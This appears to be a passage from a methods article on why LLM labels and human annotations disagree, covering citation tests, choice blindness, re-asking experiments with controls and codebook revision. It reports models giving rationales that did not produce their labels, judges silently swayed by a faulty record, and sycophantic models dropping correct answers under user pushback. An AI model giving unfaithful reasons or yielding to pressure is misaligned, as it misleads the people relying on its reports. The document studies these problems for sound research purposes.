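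The scores in the first two rows are partly a result of design, because MaRC searches for text that will do well on both measures and ISR searches for text whose removal changes the prediction most. Even so, ISR's sufficiency was barely better than that of random words. These programs also extracted text from a fairly small classifier, whereas a chat model asked for a quotation would normally return something readable. The study does show that a deletion score can't replace a support check, because a fragment may change a prediction without giving a lawyer anything to agree or disagree with.

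### The right verdict for the right reason

A label can also depend on something outside the documents, which no citation would reveal. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four model judges to check answers that cited internet standards. In 48 of the answers, a newer standard had replaced the one cited. The judges received the title, date and abstract of both standards. A judge got credit only if it gave the replacement as its reason for objecting, since a judge that objected for some other reason hadn't found the fault.

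The researchers paired each faulty answer with matched controls. One control kept the same answer but moved the date in the question to before the newer standard existed, which made the answer correct. A judge that rejected every answer based on an old standard would fail this control, but these judges almost always passed it.

In some runs, the judges also received a line from a record of which standards were still in force. The researchers had removed half of the replacements from this record, so for 24 of the faulty answers it wrongly listed the old standard as current. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

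| Judge | Documents only | Documents and faulty record | Same record, with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had the same documents each time, so the record line must have changed their verdicts. When they missed a fault, they nearly always passed the answer without comment, which left no sign of the record's influence. Someone who saw only those verdicts might think the judges had overlooked the newer standard. A similar line in a labeling prompt, such as a database entry stating that a company "supports outside testing", could determine the label while the model quotes sentence 4. Running the prompt again without the line would reveal this.

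Giving the right reason doesn't prove that it produced the label either. The judges also saw pairs in which a newer standard had updated an older one without replacing it. When given only the documents, they wrongly reported a replacement in 6 to 9 of the 33 pairs with nearly identical titles, but in none of the 15 pairs with different titles. Some of their correct findings may therefore have rested on the resemblance between the two documents.

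### Can people report why they chose a label?

Human citations are self-reports too, and psychologists have long doubted the accuracy of such reports. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't observe the causes of their judgments and instead name causes that seem plausible. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings without knowing that the pairs were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

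Another of their experiments was close to a deletion test. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* and reported its emotional impact. Some versions left out one or both of two short passages. The passages made no detectable difference to the reported impact, yet most students who had read them said the passages had increased the impact. An annotator could similarly cite a striking sentence that had no effect on the label.

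People will even give reasons for choices they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. This effect is called choice blindness.

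Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found the same effect with written opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They secretly reversed the meaning of two statements in a survey that people had just completed, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view. Many then argued for it. This is another reason not to collect quotations for old labels, since annotators might defend a label they had recorded by mistake.

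Several researchers have replied that self-reports can be accurate under the right conditions. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report effects that the experiments had hidden from them. No single shopper could see that position mattered, because the pattern appeared only in the totals across shoppers. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, but are less reliable when they have to reconstruct their reasons later. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but had an interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. In those trials, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

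Labeling documents is closer to these favorable conditions than judging stockings or faces. The annotator has the relevant text at hand, the codebook defines what should count, and the annotator can cite a passage while deciding. This makes human citations more believable, but they may still be incomplete, or the annotator may have had another reason. Researchers can't easily run a deletion test on one person, because that person would remember the missing sentence. They could give two similar groups the document with and without the sentence, which would show whether the sentence usually matters but not whether it influenced a particular annotator.

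### How an unfaithful citation changes the diagnosis

An unfaithful citation can make missed evidence look like a difference of interpretation. Suppose the model answers "yes" because of a sentence about tests by company staff, without using sentence 4. When asked for support, it quotes sentence 4 instead. The human also cites sentence 4 but answers "no", because "will seek" is too weak. Since their citations match, they appear to disagree about those two words. But if the model would have answered "no" after properly considering sentence 4, the disagreement came from missed evidence. A new rule about "will seek" may not help then, because the model didn't use the sentence that contains it.

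Citations can also differ when both labels rest on the same passage. Suppose both sides base their labels on sentence 4 and disagree about "will seek", but the model then cites a sentence about a partnership with an outside laboratory because it sounds more persuasive. Each side then seems to have missed the passage the other cited. The team might split the policy into shorter parts or improve its search tool, but the model and the human would still disagree about "will seek".

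| What happened | What the citations suggest | Likely wasted repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored sentence 4, then quoted it as support | A difference of interpretation | Rewriting the definition of a commitment |
| Both relied on sentence 4, but the model quoted another sentence | Missed evidence | Changing how the model receives or searches the text |

The first error is probably more common when a policy has one obvious sentence on the subject. A model or person looking for support after choosing a label will tend to cite that sentence, even if something else produced the label. The citations will then overlap more than the evidence actually used, and comparing them will overstate how often the model and the annotator interpreted the same text differently.

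## How can a diagnosis be tested, and what should change as a result?

The most direct way to check a diagnosis is to show the model or the annotator the passage that only the other cited, ask for the label again, and see whether the label changes. Researchers can run this test on a sample of disagreements before paying for a fix.

### How to run the test

For each disagreement in the sample, researchers would:

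1. List the passages that only one side cited.
2. Choose a control passage of similar length from the same document that has no bearing on the question.
3. Give the model the codebook, the whole document and a passage that only the human cited, and ask for a label. Separately, do the same with the control passage.
4. Do the same with the human, using a passage that only the model cited.
5. Compare how often the label changed with the relevant passage and with the control.

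The request should use the same wording each time, for example, "Please label this document. Consider all of it, including the passage below." It shouldn't reveal the other side's label or who chose the passage.

Researchers can run a model many times on the same document to measure how often its answer changes for a single disagreement. People remember the document, so it is better to show each person either the relevant passage or the control, chosen at random, and compare how often answers change across many disagreements.

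In Case B of the constructed policy, the model cites only sentence 4, which promises to "seek" outside testing, and answers "yes". The human also cites sentence 11, which exempts minor updates, and answers "no". Suppose researchers run the model 20 times with sentence 11 and 20 times with a control sentence about where the company publishes its policy. The table gives three possible results.

| "No" answers with sentence 11 | "No" answers with the control | Likely explanation |
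|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The model had missed sentence 11 |
| 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The model doesn't count a minor update as a release |
| 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | The model's label is unstable, whichever passage it receives |

The passage's effect is the difference between the two rates. If the counts of "no" answers are 17 and 2, the effect is 85% − 10%, or 75 percentage points. If they are 12 and 11, the effect is only 5 points. Without a control, a researcher might have concluded in the second case that the model had missed the exemption.

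To test the human's answer, researchers can remove sentence 11 and see whether the human still answers "no" because of "will seek". They have no new text to show the human, because the model cited none.

In Case A, both sides cite only sentence 4, so the test draws each side's attention to that sentence again. If neither label changes more often than it does with a control sentence, the diagnosis that the two sides interpret sentence 4 differently holds up. If the model switches to "no", it probably hadn't relied on the sentence it quoted. Deleting the sentence is another way to test for this problem. Sentence 11 would be a bad control here because it could change the answer, even though neither side cited it.

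The control is imperfect because pointing to an exemption also hints at the answer the researchers expect, while pointing to a sentence about where the company publishes its policy does not. A second control using a sentence on a related subject, such as tests by company staff, would make the comparison stricter.

### Why labels change without new evidence

Models often change their answers for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and asked again. They showed the model its first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

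| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |

When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. A re-asking test that continues the original conversation could therefore miss real cases of missed evidence, because the model tends to keep a label that is still visible. It is safer to test both the relevant passage and the control in new conversations.

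Telling the model which label the human chose might cause the opposite error, where the model adopts that label without using the passage. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice shifted Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated accuracy justified.

Newer models still respond to pressure, some much more than others. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven models judge whether the behavior in short moral stories was wrong, then added a line from a user and asked for the verdict again. As a control, they ran the same conversation without the user's line, and they subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed there from the rate with the line.

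The effect of the user's wording varied by model. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, but mild doubt without an opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite opinion added 13 points and mild doubt added 22. Neither wording had much effect on Claude Opus 5. If a re-asking prompt sounds like a challenge, a difference between two models may reflect how they respond to challenges rather than how much evidence they missed.

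The models' answers were least stable on close cases. Huang and Zhang had first asked each model about each story 21 times. The opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the model's answers were clearly mixed than on stories where all 21 agreed. Disagreements between models and people probably include many close cases, so a control rate measured on easy documents would be too low.

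A changed label isn't necessarily a better one either. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that when a user pushed back, two small models gave up correct answers about 42% of the time but replaced wrong answers with correct ones only 12% to 14% of the time. The re-asking test shows whether a passage matters to the model or annotator who sees it, but somebody still has to decide which label follows the codebook.

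People can also label a text differently when they return to it, even if they mark much the same passages. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each segment, three times over several months. The expert divided the myths in similar places each time, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but agreement on the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. This is an extreme case, since the labels were very open to interpretation and only one person took part.

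Two studies with more ordinary tasks found the same instability. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation project, and their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha. Some of the changes may have been improvements, because the annotators had gained experience. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored some texts, including a control set on which they had barely disagreed. The control scores also changed, mostly by up to 25 points. Without a control passage, researchers could mistake this ordinary variation for a sign that annotators had missed evidence.

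### Why each side should see the passage but not the label

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people and models see one another's labels. They used public comments on a US proposal about which foods stores must stock to accept federal food benefits. Four models and one person each labeled 40 comments and supported each label with a quotation. Each model then saw all four models' labels and could revise its own. The person saw the models' original and revised labels, with a sample quotation for each idea.

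The researchers grouped labels with similar meanings so that a change in wording alone wouldn't normally count as a revision. The table shows what each labeler did in the second round.

| | Kept own label | Adopted another's label | Gave a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
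| Person | 47.5% | 30% | 22.5% |

The person revised more often than any model, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the person saw more labels and also quotations. The study had no control in which labelers simply tried again, so some of the revisions might have happened anyway. The grouping also depended on a threshold that the researchers chose by inspecting the results.

The person's notes show that a quotation and a label can each prompt a revision. The person first labeled a comment from a trainee dietitian who supported the proposal as a point about the health of less affluent people, then broadened this to the health of the population because a model's quotation "showed me that the previous label had been too constricted". On a comment from a convenience store worker, the person credited a model's label, "unworkable requirements", with guiding the revision. If annotators see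 both the model's quotation and its label, researchers can't tell from the new label which one caused the change.

A larger experiment measured how strongly labels alone can influence people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the main part, workers applied 20 labels to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw no suggestions. Five workers labeled each excerpt, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three had chosen.

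The workers' majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen when workers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the researchers presented the suggestions. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't bring the share below that range. The suggestions also didn't save time.

This influence made GPT-4 look much more accurate. When Schroeder and colleagues scored it, its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had. The suggestions could also have changed the study's conclusions. The label for people who based vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

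These were online workers doing a subjective task, and experts might resist suggestions better, but the precaution takes little effort. Annotators should record their first label and citations before they see any model output. In the re-asking test, they should see the passage without the model's label or reason. Whoever decides which side was right should see the two labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model.

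*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for inferring facts about speakers from what they say, showed annotators model output only after they had made their own judgments. A study of label errors followed similar rules. In *WhoSaidIt*, the comparison still revealed evidence that annotators had missed. For example, a model recognized the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian after annotators had overlooked it.

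In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts checked existing labels by labeling the examples again, without seeing the original labels or the models' predictions. They then discussed their disagreements. In 69.3% of the changes, an expert switched to the label for a contradiction. Each disagreement began with one expert on each side, so random changes of mind should have gone about equally in both directions. The imbalance suggests that one expert had often missed a contradiction that the other had found.

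### Correcting the count

Researchers can use a tested sample to correct the totals for a whole collection. Suppose that a team has 200 disagreements, and that comparing citations assigns 80 to missed evidence and 120 to interpretation. The team tests a random sample of each. After subtracting the changes that occurred with the control passage, it finds that the relevant passage changed the label in 60% of the supposed missed-evidence cases and 10% of the supposed interpretation cases. The corrected number of missed-evidence cases is:

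0.60 × 80 + 0.10 × 120 = 48 + 12 = 60

The original count of 80 was therefore too high, because it included about 32 disagreements that the passage didn't resolve and left out only about 12 that it did.

If 60% and 10% were the raw rates, and 5% of labels also changed with the control passage, subtracting that 5% from each rate would lower the estimate from 60 cases to 50 (0.55 × 80 + 0.05 × 120).

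The estimate also has sampling error. If the team tested 30 disagreements of each kind, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 44 to 76 cases. Testing 50 of each would narrow it to about 50 to 70. Both intervals ignore uncertainty about the control rate, so the real ones would be somewhat wider. The supposed interpretation cases should also be tested, not just the supposed missed-evidence cases, because with 30 tests of each kind, one more changed label among the interpretation cases would raise the estimate by four cases.

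A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can carry the correction over to another collection. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it, the corrected share is:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of disagreements that the citation rule assigns to missed evidence, q₁ is the share of true missed-evidence cases that it identifies, and q₀ is the share of all other cases that it correctly excludes. In the example, p is 80/200, or 0.40. The rule identifies 48 of the 60 true cases, so q₁ is 0.80, and it correctly excludes 108 of the other 140, so q₀ is about 0.77. The formula gives 0.17 / 0.57, or 0.30, which matches the true share of 60 out of 200.

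If the rule then assigned half the disagreements in a new collection to missed evidence, the corrected share would be about 47.5%. This assumes the rule works equally well on the new documents, which is doubtful if they are much longer or were annotated with a different codebook.

The correction also needs a reasonably good rule. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. An error of two percentage points in p shifts the result by 3.5 points when the denominator is 0.57, but by 20 points when it is 0.10. In the second case, the team would do better to test more disagreements directly.

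### Checks that don't need citations

Many existing datasets have no citations, and collecting them can change the labels. Without citations, researchers can still look for documents that divide people as well as models. In their political science comparison, Nakamura and colleagues set aside each of the three doctoral students' labels in turn and checked whether the other two students agreed on each text.

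In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models' average agreement with a student was about 0.89 on texts where the other two students agreed and 0.66 on texts where they didn't. In the other seven studies, the figures were about 0.81 and 0.65. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided the students. When several models split over a safety policy, a second human label would therefore be more useful than a label from another model.

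Nakamura and colleagues take this as evidence that the text or the codebook is ambiguous. That is plausible for their studies, but an exemption buried in a long policy could also divide both people and models, because only some of them would find it. A split shows which documents are difficult but not why, so a sample of them still needs the re-asking test.

Some documents may remain ambiguous even with a good codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a label on them. If 40 of 100 policies clearly commit to outside testing, 45 clearly don't, and 15 are ambiguous, the share that commits is between 40% and 55%.

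The error-decomposition method by Xu and colleagues also requires no citations. It compares a model's error rate with that of new human annotators. They tested it on four educational tasks with ordered labels, such as rating how far a teacher builds on a student's remark. They counted an error of one step on the scale as a boundary error and a larger one as a conceptual error. Two graduate students labeled 40 examples per task, so the extra human work was modest.

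The researchers found that GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but that the errors they attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They concluded that better models can't do much about ambiguity in a task. However, their formula would produce some of this stability whatever caused the errors. If humans err on 10% of examples and a model errs on 30%, the formula attributes 7.5 points of the model's errors to the task. If a better model errs on 20%, the formula attributes 6.7 points to the task, a drop of less than one point even though total errors fell by ten. The formula also doesn't account for whether the humans and the model erred on the same examples.

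The table compares these two checks with the re-asking test.

| Check | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asking test | Citations and new labels for a sample | Whether a particular passage changes the label |
| Disagreement among models | Labels from several models | Which documents are likely to divide people |
| Error decomposition | Reference labels and two new annotators for a sample | Roughly how difficult the whole task is for people |

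### Choosing a repair

The result of the re-asking test determines which repair to try.

| Result | Repair |
|---|---|
| The model changes its label when shown the passage | Improve the search step, shorten the input, or tell the model to look for exceptions |
| The human changes their label when shown the passage | Correct the reference label |
| Neither changes | Add a rule to the codebook and relabel all documents with similar wording |
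| Both change and still disagree | Make sure both see the passages, and add a rule |
| The label changes as often with the control | Collect several labels and treat the document as ambiguous if they remain split |

If neither side changes its label, it is worth asking each whether the other label is also acceptable. In *ToxiREX*, most annotators who still disagreed after reviewing a comment accepted that the other answers were based on a valid reading of it. If both labels are acceptable and the study doesn't need a single answer, the codebook could allow both.

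*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping the original label, the revised label and the reason for the change when a correction is uncertain. This makes a bad correction easier to reverse. The guide also recommends running the annotation again after every round of changes.

Reference labels often need correcting. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 46 examples on which at least one of two models appeared to be wrong. The human annotators turned out to be wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 apparent errors and 13 of GPT-4o's 31.

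But correcting labels only where the model disagrees gives the model an unfair advantage, because these corrections can raise its score but never lower it. Researchers also need to check some labels on which both sides agree. The argument study speculates that errors are very rare among these, but *Beyond the Keyword* (2026) reviewed 1,000 Arabic social media posts about anxiety that two people had labeled, and changed 120 of the 511 labels (23.5%) on which the two had agreed.

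The final label can also differ from both original ones, as it did for 80 of the other 489 posts, on which the two annotators had disagreed. A reviewer who has to choose between the model's label and the human's would get such cases wrong. The researchers didn't record reasons for these decisions, so nobody can tell how many came from missed evidence and how many from unclear definitions.

### Does revising the codebook help?

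A new rule helps only if annotators and models apply it correctly to documents they haven't seen. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to revise a codebook with 29 labels for what tutors do in mathematics lessons. Two experts had written an early version, then spent six months labeling lessons, discussing disagreements and improving it. The researchers went back to the early version and used six models to find remarks it didn't classify clearly.

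They then tried three ways of using the experts' time. The experts edited codebook revisions a model had proposed, answered a model's questions about unclear rules, or labeled contested remarks and explained their choices. In the last two cases, a model used the answers or explanations to rewrite the codebook. The six models then applied each version of the codebook to 4,032 remarks the experts had already labeled. The table gives the best result for each method.

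| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | Not reported separately |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edited a model's revisions | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labeled and explained contested remarks | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Revised by experts over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours for the whole project |

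The model working alone could find contested remarks, but it didn't know which label the experts would consider right.

Having experts label and explain contested remarks helped most where the models had disagreed most. For the ten labels with the most disagreement, the F1 score rose from 0.295 with the early codebook to 0.568. The experts couldn't see the models' labels while they worked, so those labels couldn't influence them directly.

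The result doesn't show that three hours of work can replace six months. The experts had already finished the six-month project, and they labeled the contested remarks last, after trying the other two methods, so their explanations could draw on everything they had learned. The test also measured agreement with the same two experts' own labels, in a single project. A team starting from scratch might gain much less.

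Some revisions made the models less accurate. When He and colleagues combined the expert-edited entries with the original entries for all other labels, accuracy fell to 52.0%, slightly lower than with the early version. A clearer definition of one label can lead models to apply it to cases that belong under another.

The kind of error may help determine what to change. Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples near the boundary when most errors are one step off on a scale, and rewriting the definition when they are larger. On the task about teachers building on students' remarks, where human errors were mostly boundary errors, the best results came from using 200 more labeled examples to improve the prompt. On a task about tutors' teaching moves, where conceptual errors dominated, changing the prompt helped very little. The evidence covers only four tasks, so this is a reasonable first guess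 rather than a firm rule.

For the safety policies, a team could write its rule about "seek" and "aim for" using half of the disputed policies, then test it on the other half. The team should also relabel some policies that nobody disputed, to check that the new rule doesn't change labels that were already right.
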